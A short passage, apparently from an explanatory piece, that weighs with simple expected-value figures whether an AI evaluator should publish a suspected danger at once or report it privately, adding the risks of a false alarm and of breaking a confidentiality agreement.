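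The evaluator may also be wrong. If it is only 40% sure that the danger is real, an expected benefit of 10 becomes 4. With L still at 2, publishing at once is then worse than staying private, though starting privately and publishing later remains best if nothing is lost by waiting. A false alarm could also damage the evaluator's reputation, and a developer might sue an evaluator that broke a confidentiality agreement. The calculation leaves out both risks, and including them would make publication less attractive.
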